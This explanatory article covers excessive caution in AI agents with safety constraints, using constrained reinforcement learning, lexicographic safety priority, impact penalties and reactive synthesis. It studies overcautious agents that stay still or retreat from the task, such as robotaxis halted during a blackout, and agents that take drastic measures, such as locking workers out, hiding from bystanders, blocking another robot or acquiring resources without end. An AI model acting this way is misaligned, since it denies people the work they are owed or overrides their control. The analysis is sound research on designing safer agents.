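# Excessive Caution in Agents with Safety Constraints

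## Rewards, costs and safe states

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis and programs that run errands on someone's computer are all agents. Designers usually give an agent safety constraints along with its goal, such as cleaning the floor without breaking anything. An agent is excessively cautious when it obeys its constraints but fails to achieve its goal, as when a robot vacuum cleaner avoids breaking anything by never leaving its dock, and so never cleans the floor.

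Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard model divides the agent's activity into steps. At each step the world is in some state s, which includes everything relevant to the next choice, such as the robot's position and speed and the locations of the vases. The agent takes an action a, and the next state depends on s and a, usually with some chance involved. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule can include randomness, so π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

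After each step, the agent receives a reward, r(s, a), which measures progress on the task, and a separate cost, c(s, a), which counts safety violations. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) presents Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that use both scores. In one task, a small robot drives across a floor toward a goal circle. It earns reward for moving closer to the circle and more for entering it. The cost is 1 for any step in which the robot drives into a marked hazard area or knocks a fragile block, and 0 otherwise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a later edition of the suite, which adds new robots and tasks that follow the same pattern.

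To judge a whole policy, one adds up each score over a run and averages over all the runs the policy might produce:

J_r(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

Here E stands for the expected value, t numbers the steps, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later steps count for less. A constrained Markov decision process, the formalism that Eitan Altman introduced in 1999 and that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) review in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, combines the two totals into one problem:

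maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d, and a policy that stays within it is called feasible. Solving the problem amounts to discarding every infeasible policy and ranking the rest by reward alone, so no amount of reward can make up for exceeding the limit.

The agent also gains nothing by reducing cost below d. Ray and his co-authors justify this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. An agent that solved the problem exactly would therefore stand still only if no feasible policy earned more reward. Needless stillness must come from a limit that is too tight, an instruction to minimize risk instead of capping it, a learning procedure that stalls, or doubt about which actions are safe.

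The formula also assumes that at least one feasible policy exists, as Kushwaha and colleagues state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees this by assuming that the designer already has some policies whose expected cost is below d by a known margin. The null action, which means doing nothing or the nearest thing to it, is such a policy for many robots but not for a car in the fast lane.

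A limit on expected cost is a limit on an average over runs, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out. With d = 1, a policy that causes ten violations in one run out of ten and none in the other nine satisfies the limit. Designers who find that unacceptable can impose a chance constraint, which keeps the probability of a violation below a stated limit, or require that violations never happen. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* for requiring zero violations wherever any violation would be a catastrophe, since a positive limit then permits some catastrophes.

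### Why safety has its own score

A simpler design would combine both scores into one, r − λc, and let the agent maximize that. The penalty weight λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. Ray and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the right λ from the desired level of safety before training. If λ is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may fail to learn anything.

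Sometimes no right weight exists. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example, restated here in terms of cost and with convenient numbers. An agent starts on the left side of a room three times in four and on the right otherwise, and it makes a single choice. From the left, it can stay put for no reward or cross over for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it collects a reward of 1 at no cost. The designer allows an expected cost of up to 0.25.

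| Policy on the left side | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cross one time in three | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Never cross | 0.25 | 0 |

The best feasible policy crosses one time in three, but a penalty can't reliably produce it. Crossing is worth 1 − λ, so if λ is below 1, the agent always crosses and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it never crosses and leaves the whole allowance unused. At exactly λ = 1, every policy in the table scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle row.

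*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the same jump occurs in a smooth problem with one variable. The task is to minimize cos x while keeping sin x at or below some ε less than 1, with x between 0 and π/2. If the two are combined in a weighted sum, every weight on sin x below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint. Every weight above 1 gives x = 0, an excessively cautious solution that satisfies the constraint with room to spare but gives the objective its worst possible value.

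Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it can take repeated training. Ramirez and his co-authors describe a neural network that had to do without at least half of its parameters, where a systematic search for the penalty weight took seven full training runs. They also argue that a stated limit helps accountability because anyone can check it and relaxing it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. This argument seems to me to be as much about engineering culture as mathematics.

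They accept that a penalty may work better than a constraint for a soft preference, meaning one consideration among several, and that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

### What "safe" covers

A separate cost score can still be wrong, and *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes two ways this can happen. In a specification error, the reward, cost and constraint all omit the hazard. In cost underestimation, the hazard is included, but the agent's predictions understate it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can also satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a badly written reward.

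Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone has to write the cost function, so the method only moves the difficulty around. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than instructions about what to do, because a rule against striking a human holds whatever the robot is building. That is a fair reason to keep reward and cost separate, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the cost function still omits any hazard that nobody wrote down or taught.

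In this field, "safe" therefore means only that the agent has not violated the constraint as written. A degenerate safe state satisfies the constraint but defeats the purpose for which the designer built the agent. Degenerate safe states take three forms.

**Staying still.** On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog and delays that added to congestion. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) quotes a company statement that some cars "remained stationary longer than usual". A stationary car avoids causing a collision in the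 junction, but it also blocks the junction. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped taxis could hold up emergency crews in an earthquake or a fire.

**Retreating from the task.** An overcautious agent may move away from its goal instead of staying still. Wagner and colleagues used several established algorithms to train simulated robots with a cost limit of zero. On a task with a goal circle and many hazards, the robot trained with one of these algorithms had an average reward of −1.3, counting every run with a violation as zero. The task rewards progress toward the goal, so a robot that stayed still would have scored about zero, while this one had, on balance, moved away from the goal. Despite retreating, it avoided violations in only 86% of its runs.

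**Taking extreme measures to secure safety.** Suppose a robot works beside people in a workshop, and its cost function counts the times it strikes a human. If it can control the doors, it can keep the count at zero by locking everyone out, but then it no longer helps the workers it was there to help. A better specification would rule this out by stating what the robot may do as well as what it must avoid. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends this kind of specification, one that states what it protects, which situations count as hazards, when the condition must hold and what authority the agent has.

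### Excessive and justified caution

None of these behaviors is a fault in itself, because stopping is sometimes the right thing to do. A test has to separate those cases from the rest. A policy is too cautious only if another available policy does the task at a risk the designer would accept. "Available" means that the agent's body and information allow it. For example, a robot that cannot see around corners cannot use a policy that depends on doing so.

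In the crossing example, whether an agent that never crosses is too cautious depends on the allowance. With an allowance of 0.25, it is too cautious, because crossing one time in three would double its reward and stay within the limit. If the designer cuts the allowance to zero, never crossing is the only feasible policy, so it is justified.

So the test works only if the designer first sets an acceptable level of risk. Across all runs, the retreating robot averaged a reward of −1.5 and a cost of 9.3, while one trained with Wagner and colleagues' method averaged a reward of 2.4 and a cost of 18. Under a cost limit of 25, a common choice for this benchmark, the second robot is an acceptable alternative, so the first is too cautious. Under a limit of 10, the second robot is unacceptable, and no other algorithm in the comparison produced a robot that met the limit with a positive reward. The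 experiment set a limit of zero, which neither robot met.

However, an agent can be too cautious even for a designer who tolerates no risk. Wagner and his co-authors also construct a small problem in which the agent first decides whether to enter a risky state and, if it enters, chooses between a safe action and a dangerous one. Entering and then acting safely earns reward at zero cost, while staying out also has zero cost but earns nothing. Staying out therefore gives up reward without reducing cost, yet a common training method can get stuck close to that policy.

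The San Francisco taxis are harder to judge. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they had a workable alternative to waiting at many junctions. The company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and afterwards changed the software to make cars cross more decisively. This is good evidence that its designers came to see much of the waiting as unnecessary, but it does not settle whether any particular car should have moved, since some of those junctions may really have been unclear.

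Reward alone may not show that a safety measure is too extreme. A robot that locks people out of the workshop may still assemble parts at full speed and earn a high reward. Whether it "does the task" depends on the purpose behind the reward, and a robot that slowed down whenever someone came near would serve that purpose better, at a small risk.

In other cases, staying still is correct. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), a study of robots that take spoken or written commands, holds that a robot should stay still by default when it has received no instruction or cannot carry out the instruction in its current scene. In both cases the robot has no task it can do, so no other policy would complete one. When an instruction is only uncertain, the robot may well be able to carry it out at an acceptable risk, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* explicitly states that safety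 does not mean refusing every such request.

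## What an agent does when told to make safety as likely as possible

A constrained decision problem caps expected cost, and the agent gains nothing by going below the cap. People can easily ask for something stronger without noticing. If they tell an agent to make an accident as unlikely as possible, they set no level of risk that counts as low enough.

### Four plans for one shift

Imagine a robot that carries parcels along an office corridor. People use the corridor too, and the safety constraint concerns collisions with them. At the start of each shift the robot picks one of four plans, with these invented results:

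| Plan | Deliveries | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Take the slow route | 8 | 0.001 |
| Take the direct route | 10 | 0.01 |
| Lock everyone out of the corridor first | 9 | 0.00005 |

Even a parked robot poses some risk, because someone may trip over it. Locking the doors halves that risk, to one collision in 20,000 shifts, because hardly anyone is then in the corridor.

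Suppose the designer tells the robot to maximize the probability that a shift passes without a collision. If the robot can't control the doors, it stays on the charger, because that gives a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.999 and 0.99 for its other options. It gives up eight deliveries a shift to avoid one extra collision in about 1,100 shifts. If it can control the doors, it locks everyone out, which raises the probability to 0.99995. It then makes nine deliveries, but they don't affect its choice, since it would lock the doors even if doing so took the whole shift.

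Let p(a) be the probability of a violation under option a, and let a₀ be the null action. The agent chooses the option with the smallest p(a). It is paralysed when that option is a₀, and it goes to extremes when that option is a drastic act. It does useful work only when useful work is the safest option, as continuing to drive may be for a car in the fast lane.

Reward is not part of this condition, so making deliveries more valuable doesn't change what the agent does. New abilities can, because adding options can lower the smallest p(a) but never raise it. An agent that is paralysed while it can do little may therefore take drastic actions once it can do more. A better sensor could also get the robot moving, but only if it made a delivery run safer than sitting on the charger.

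Locking the doors is also hard to rule out by giving deliveries more weight. It yields more deliveries than the slow route at a twentieth of the risk, so any sensible rule based only on these two columns will rank it above the slow route. That includes a limit on risk, which the next section discusses. The plan is bad because it keeps people from reaching their offices, and neither column records that.

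### Ranking safety strictly above reward

One apparent fix is to keep deliveries in the objective but rank them below safety. The agent chooses the safest option and uses reward only to decide between options that are equally safe. Researchers call this a lexicographic ordering, because words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match.

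Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this ordering from an axiom they call Safety First. Take any two prospects that are certain to be safe, and add to one of them a probability ε of a critically unsafe outcome. The axiom makes that prospect the worse of the two, however good it otherwise is and however small ε is. Together with standard assumptions about rational preference, this gives a simple rule. If one option is safe with probability α and worth u when safe, and another is safe with probability β and worth v when safe, then

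the first is at least as good as the second if and only if α > β, or α = β and u ≥ v.

So reward counts only when α and β are exactly equal. No two rows of the table tie, so the delivery robot behaves as it did before. If the slow route's risk fell to 0.0001000001, the robot would still stay on the charger.

Shakerinava and his co-authors illustrate the rule with a small map on which leaving certain squares has a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting square, the agent turns left and forgoes a high reward on the right, because left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward. The two directions tie because every dangerous square on the map has the same risk. An agent that estimates risks from experience will rarely find two that are exactly equal.

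Ties are more common when the risk is zero. In another of their examples, an unsafe region lies between an agent and its target, and the agent's risk is the share of its path inside that region. Many paths avoid the region completely, so the agent takes the shortest of those and reaches the target. Strict priority therefore does no harm where useful actions carry no risk, which is possible in a simulation but unlikely in a crowded corridor. Strict priority also guarantees a best policy that needs no randomness and does not depend on where the agent starts, which a constraint does not. But Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the method suits only objectives that nobody should trade off against each other, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

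*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example of how much reward an agent can lose by giving safety strict priority. The agent has three actions, with violation scores of 0, −0.2 and −1, where 0 is best, and reward scores of 10, 15 and 20. Under strict priority it chooses the first, even if the designer would gladly accept a violation score of −0.2 for 50% more reward. The paper proposes a tolerance margin, set by an expert, that gives the agent some room to prefer reward, though a margin of zero restores strict priority.

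Rounding would have a similar effect on the delivery robot. The charger, the slow route and the locked corridor all have a risk of 0.00 to two decimal places, so the robot would choose whichever allowed the most deliveries. It would take the slow route if it couldn't control the doors, but if it could, it would still lock everyone out, because it could then make nine deliveries instead of eight.

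Philosophers face the same difficulty with moral theories that rank one duty above any amount of some lesser good. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a duty applies to an act that only might breach it. If any probability above zero is enough to forbid the act, the duty forbids almost everything, since nearly any act might break a forgotten promise. If only certainty is enough, the duty almost never applies. A threshold in between can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both, because their combined risk exceeds it.

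The delivery robot is slightly better off than a person with zero tolerance for risk, who would have to reject all four plans, because a minimizer can always accept at least one. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) disputes the general criticism and argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Even if that defence works in ethics, a robot that applies the exact comparison above will stay on its charger when doing so is safer by a probability of only one in a billion.

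*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) also puts a probability first, but the probability is that of reaching the goal. It deals with planning problems in which no plan is certain to avoid a lethal accident. If such an accident has infinite cost, every plan has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between plans. Maximizing the probability of reaching the goal avoids this problem. It also removes the incentive for paralysis, because an agent that never moves never reaches the goal. However, the agent is still maximizing a probability, and the best-known arguments about extreme behaviour concern agents of this kind.

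### Never certain enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, retells the argument with a goal of ten. The agent does not stop once it has apparently made ten, because it always does better by becoming more certain that there really are ten.

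An earlier paper by Bostrom, quoted in the forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, describes an agent whose task is to make 32 paperclips. The agent tests whether it has made the right number to the right specification, and corrects any mistakes. Then it runs more tests. Each batch is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as no other action is worth more.

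Suppose an agent scores 1 if there are exactly ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. After the first count, the probability of a mistake is 0.001, and each recount, with any correction it leads to, cuts that probability by 90%. The first recount adds 0.0009 to the expected score, the second 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. Every further recount still raises the expected score, though all the recounts together can never add more than 0.001.

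*Mild optimization*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the same argument about an AI with the task of painting one car pink. Its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra pink cars don't add to the score, but the AI can't be sure that it has succeeded, and painting more cars is one way to raise the probability. It therefore ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with a probability of 0.999. More generally, the article argues that an agent will use all the energy it can get if it can always reach a slightly better prospect by spending one more erg, a tiny unit of energy.

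Bostrom's agent and the car painter are pursuing goals, but the constraint "no collision this shift" has the same form. It scores 1 if the shift ends without a collision and 0 otherwise, and the robot can always try to make a collision a little less likely. So a constraint, which looks like a limit on what an agent does, becomes another open-ended goal once the agent has to satisfy it with the highest possible probability.

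These thought experiments are about ideal maximizers, so they show which plan such an agent would rank highest, but not whether any existing machine would find it. They also assume that another improvement is always available, which may not be true. If every recount carries a small chance of bending a paperclip, counting again eventually does more harm than good, and the agent stops unless it can think of a gentler way to count.

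### Penalties on impact

Since nobody can list every hazard, some researchers have proposed penalizing an agent for changing the world more than it needs to. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses an impact penalty that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed. The designer picks a few features that summarize the state of the world. The agent predicts how those features will turn out under its policy and under a null policy. The impact is the distance between the two predictions.

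The null action has zero impact by definition, so an agent that only minimized impact would do nothing. To get work done, a designer has to add a task, and the agent then looks for the lowest-impact way to complete it.

Taylor and colleagues give the example of an agent told to build a house. Normally the owner would move in, which would affect the owner's career and the local economy for years, and the measure counts these effects as impact. The agent may therefore score better by building the house and keeping its owner out. They also imagine an agent that uses all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing it during its daily tasks, since people who notice it may behave differently. In both cases the agent finishes its task and reduces its measured impact, but at the expense of people it was supposed to help or leave alone.

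They suggest exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, because designers usually intend those. They acknowledge that this exemption doesn't always match what designers want. If the house later collapses, the collapse would be exempt because it follows from building the house, even though nobody wanted it. Spending money on materials would not be exempt, because it doesn't follow from the finished house, even though it is acceptable.

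Flaws of this sort matter more the harder the agent tries to minimize impact. Arbital points out that driving impact as close to zero as possible would tend to break any measure with even a subtle flaw, because the agent is searching for the unusual plans that the measure gets wrong. An agent that stopped once the impact was fairly low would be less likely to find those plans. This approach is called mild optimization, and later sections develop it using thresholds and quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random among good ordinary actions.

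Penalizing side effects can make an agent interfere more. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested agents in a simple grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi, and taking the sushi off the belt counts as interference. With no penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time and scored 0.8. The paper then added penalties for reducing what the agent could still reach or achieve, compared with the starting state. Under two such penalties, the agent removed the sushi and scored 0. The belt was going to change the scene whatever the agent did, and the agent was penalized for that change, so it had a reason to prevent it. The same penalties gave nearly optimal behaviour when the outcome was instead compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

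The choice of comparison removed the problem in this case. It would not help the owner of the house, because the measure there already compares against doing nothing.

### Meeting a specification by blocking someone else

In reactive synthesis, a computer program takes a logical specification and constructs a controller that provably satisfies it. The specification usually has the form A ⇒ G, meaning that if the environment satisfies the assumptions A, the controller must deliver the guarantees G. This formula is also true whenever A is false, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. A controller can therefore satisfy its specification by making the environment break an assumption instead of delivering the guarantees.

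An agent told to make safety as likely as possible may take no action. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) considers a system that must grant each request one step after it arrives. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests but never repeats one before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either stop after its first request or make another before receiving a grant. Either way an assumption fails, so the system meets its specification without granting any requests.

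Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour in the output of slugs, an existing synthesis tool. In their example, a robot in a maze three cells wide and two cells high has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The maze also contains a moving obstacle, which is really a second robot, and the specification assumes that it will keep visiting the other two corners. The walls force both robots through the middle column, so each has to wait for the other to clear it.

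In the intended solution, the robot and the obstacle take turns. In the strategy that slugs produced, the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the obstacle is slow to start, the robot parks in the middle passage instead. Either way, the obstacle can no longer visit both of its corners. This violates the assumption that it will, so the robot never has to visit its own corners. The parked robot does not do its task, and it keeps the obstacle, which is also a robot, from doing its own.

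Majumdar and his co-authors compared slugs' standard algorithm with their new one, which does not allow blocking, on mazes of five sizes. They also ran the standard algorithm on modified mazes where blocking was impossible because the obstacle could move two steps at a time and jump over the robot. The numbers below are counts of the states in each resulting strategy, a measure of how complicated it is.

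| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | New algorithm | Standard algorithm, blocking impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | 35 |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | 1,119 |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 3,926 |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | 744 |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | 4,938 |

In the original mazes, the standard algorithm produced a blocking strategy every time, and blocking was always far simpler than taking turns.

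The locked corridor works the same way. "If a person is in the corridor, the robot does not hit them" is true whenever nobody is in the corridor, whatever the robot does. The synthesis tool was not maximizing anything, since any strategy that met the specification was acceptable. So an agent can take drastic measures even under a fixed requirement if it can make the requirement's condition false, and capping risk would not remove this loophole.

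*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) had already warned against assumptions that a system can falsify. The new algorithm instead restricts the system's strategy so that the environment always has some way to fulfil the assumptions made about it. For the delivery robot, the corresponding rule would be to always leave people a way through the corridor.

The extra requirement does not worsen the standard growth estimate for the computation, though in practice the new algorithm took about ten times as long in the taller mazes. The requirement concerns what could still happen, so watching a single run is not enough to check it. Majumdar and colleagues also note that the environment may be less flexible than the algorithm assumes. For example, if the obstacle had to return to the lower left corner to recharge before going on, the robot's approved strategy could still block it. *Adaptive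 Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) notes that strategies of this type do not handle an environment that meets only some of the assumptions made about it. It proposes preparing a separate strategy for each combination of assumptions and choosing among them as the system observes what the environment does.

### Whether effort and limited ability prevent this

Counting, hiding and locking doors all take effort, and real agents have limited time, energy and intelligence, which might keep them from going to extremes. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since it applies only if extra precautions have no downside that matters to the agent. Commenters on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* propose penalizing the agent for using resources or giving it a reason to halt quickly. With the recounting numbers above, a penalty of 0.00001 per recount would stop the agent after two, because a third would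 add only 0.000009.

The objection holds when the agent's objective includes a penalty for effort that can outweigh a small gain in certainty. An electricity bill that the owner pays does not affect the agent's choices if the objective omits it. The objection also fails if the objective ranks safety strictly above saving effort, because the agent will then put any amount of effort into any gain in safety.

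A well-designed penalty on effort can stop the delivery robot from locking the doors, but it won't get the robot to make deliveries. Locking the doors raises the probability of a safe shift by 0.00005 compared with staying on the charger, so any penalty above that amount deters it. The robot then goes back to the charger, which takes no effort. The instruction to maximize safety gives no weight to deliveries, so the designer has to add some to send the robot out on the slow route.

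Drastic measures can also take little effort. Locking a door is easier than making eight careful trips past people, and in the mazes the blocking strategies were the simplest ones. Arbital adds that a capable agent could, with little effort, build a second AI to do the hard optimizing. A penalty on effort would therefore have to count the work of everything the agent sets in motion. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that take little to achieve make it less worthwhile for an agent to invest in infrastructure or in its own intelligence. That is a good reason to give the robot one shift at a time, though it could still lock a door during that shift.

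Limited ability also gives some protection. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that many AI systems avoided excessive optimization simply because they lacked the resources and capabilities, and that this protection would become less reliable as systems improved. It also prevents only extreme measures, since a robot that can't work the locks can still avoid risk by staying on its charger.

A robot that doesn't know the exact risks may even leave the charger. Suppose it has no control over the doors and estimates each plan's risk by counting collisions over 1,000 shifts. It has about a 37% chance of seeing no collisions on the slow route. That route would then look at least as safe as the charger, and a robot that broke ties by choosing the plan with more deliveries would take it. After 10,000 shifts on each plan, the robot would almost certainly have learned that the charger is safer and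 would stay there.

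## Choosing how much risk to allow

A designer can get the delivery robot to leave its charger by setting a limit on risk. Every plan within the limit then counts as safe enough, and the robot picks the one with the most deliveries. The plan it picks depends on how low the limit is, how the designer states it and how long it applies.

### Four ways to state a limit

Let C be the number of violations in one run, such as a single shift. Designers mostly use four kinds of limit on C:

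| What the designer limits | Formula |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d |
| Probability of any violation | P(C ≥ 1) ≤ δ |
| Average of the worst cases | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| Zero violations | P(C ≥ 1) = 0 |

The limit on expected cost is the one in a constrained Markov decision process, here without discounting. The limit on the probability of any violation is a chance constraint. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, the average number of violations in the worst fraction α of runs. Its formula is

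CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of ( ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α )

and the ν that gives the minimum marks where the worst runs begin.

Two imaginary robots show how these limits differ. One bumps into a single person in 20 of every 1,000 shifts. The other bumps into no one for 999 shifts, then bumps into 20 people in the next.

| Robot | Expected bumps per shift | Probability of any bump | Average bumps in the worst 1% of shifts |
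|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered bumps | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| One terrible shift | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2 |

Both robots satisfy an expected-cost limit of 0.02. A chance constraint of 0.01 rules out the robot with scattered bumps but allows the one with the terrible shift, because it limits the probability of a shift with any bumps, not the number of bumps. A CVaR limit of 1.5 over the worst 1% of shifts allows the robot with scattered bumps and rules out the other. Requiring zero violations rules out both. A chance constraint therefore makes sense when a single violation is already a disaster, and CVaR makes sense when the severity of a bad run matters.

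A designer can also cap the total damage in each run, instead of the average across runs. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can keep going left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay at five, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy earns the same average reward as the first, but it does no damage in about 17% of runs and more than ten units in about 13%.

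A cap of 5 that holds in every run is a budget. It is less strict than a ban, but *Saute RL* (2022) points out that it is much stricter than the same cap on the average or on CVaR. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list budgets among seven common formulations, along with caps that apply at every step. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a looser version of a budget, which limits the probability that total cost exceeds a threshold.

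When the limit is zero, limiting the average cost is equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if that probability is zero. Wagner and colleagues use this fact to turn a ban on violations into an ordinary constrained problem with a limit of 0.

### The delivery robot under a limit

Suppose the robot can't control the doors. It can stay on the charger (no deliveries, risk 0.0001), take the slow route (8 deliveries, risk 0.001) or take the direct route (10 deliveries, risk 0.01). If a shift never has more than one collision, the expected number of collisions equals the probability of one, so the same limit works for both.

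A risk limit of 0.002 rules out the direct route, so the robot takes the slow one. A limit of 0.0002 leaves only staying on the charger. Staying there isn't excessive caution, because no available plan does the task at a risk the designer accepts. A limit of 0.00001 or zero rules out every plan, since even a parked robot exceeds it. The designer would have to decide what the robot does in that case.

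A limit on CVaR can allow the same plans as a limit on collision probability, but the scale is different. For the worst 1% of shifts, each plan's CVaR is its collision probability divided by 0.01, so a CVaR limit of 0.2 matches a probability limit of 0.002. The same CVaR limit becomes stricter when it covers a smaller fraction of shifts. In the worst 0.01% of shifts, even the parked robot averages one collision, so any limit below 1 rules out every plan.

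These results assume that every shift's plan must meet the limit. If the limit applies only to average risk, the robot can stay within 0.0002 by taking the slow route on one shift in nine, chosen at random, and staying on the charger for the others. It then averages about 0.9 deliveries a shift. A limit on average risk therefore forces complete inactivity only if the null action alone uses up the whole limit. But people in the corridor during a delivery shift face the full risk of 0.001, which is a good reason to apply the limit to each shift.

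Now suppose the designer sets no limit and instead subtracts a penalty of λ deliveries for each expected collision. The slow route beats the direct route if

8 − 0.001λ > 10 − 0.01λ, which means λ > 222,

and it beats the charger if

8 − 0.001λ > 0 − 0.0001λ, which means λ < 8,889.

If the penalty for a collision is below about 222 deliveries, the robot takes the direct route. If it is above about 8,889, the robot stays put. At a penalty of 10,000, the slow route's extra risk is equivalent to losing nine deliveries, and the route gains only eight. A robot given that figure never leaves its charger, though someone might reasonably think hitting a person is worse than losing 10,000 deliveries.

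The range also depends on how many deliveries each route allows. If the slow route allowed only four, the penalty would have to be between about 667 and 4,444. A limit of 0.002 would select the slow route in both cases, so the designer could set the limit without knowing how many deliveries to expect.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the right weight for a fixed penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they trained a humanoid robot to squat without letting its body drop below 0.4 metres, a fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as their constrained method. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable, although they accept that more careful tuning might have helped.

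A limit on risk does not solve the problem of the locked corridor. If the robot regains control of the doors, it can lock everyone out and make nine deliveries at a risk of 0.00005. It will do this under any limit from 0.00005 up to just below 0.01, where the direct route becomes available. Tightening the limit makes the problem worse, because locking is the only plan allowed between 0.00005 and 0.0001. Any limit low enough to rule out locking also rules out every other plan. Penalties don't solve the problem either, because the robot still prefers locking at any penalty above about 100 deliveries per collision.

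The designer needs a second cost. Ji and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own limit, so the designer could count the minutes the robot keeps the corridor closed and limit them to zero. Together with a collision limit of 0.002, this sends the robot back to the slow route. However, the method works only for side effects the designer has thought of.

### How risk accumulates

Small risks add up when an agent takes them repeatedly. If an agent runs an independent risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one violation is

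1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A thousand steps may not take long. The humanoid robot chose 50 actions a second, so it would take that many in 20 seconds.

Anyone who sets a risk limit has to say what period it covers. Over 250 shifts a year, the slow route has about a 22% chance of at least one collision, and the direct route about a 92% chance. Even a robot that stays on its charger has a 2.5% chance. A limit of 0.002 per shift permits the slow route, but a limit of 0.002 per year rules out every option, including staying on the charger.

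A designer can keep the probability of any violation during a run within a limit δ by dividing δ among the steps. By Boole's inequality, that probability is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, whether or not the risks are independent. For a run with steps numbered 0 to T, limiting the risk at each step to δ/(T + 1) is therefore enough. A ten-second run of the humanoid has 500 steps, so a 5% limit on the run allows a risk of 0.0001 per step.

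Mestres and colleagues build this division into the cost. Each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe step subtracts δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. This keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and therefore the probability of any violation, at or below δ. They found that a cost recording only whether the run contained a violation tended to stall learning, possibly because it gave the robot so little information. Wachi and colleagues report that most research avoids working directly with the probability for a whole run because it is so hard.

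This substitution can make an agent more cautious than its designer intended. Suppose a robot that falls over stays on the floor for 100 steps, each of which counts as unsafe. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at 0.05 then keeps the probability of a fall at 0.0005. That is a hundred times stricter than the 5% limit the designer asked for, and it might rule out every useful policy. Discounting has the opposite effect, because it gives late violations less weight, which weakens the guarantee.

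### The dispute over zero limits

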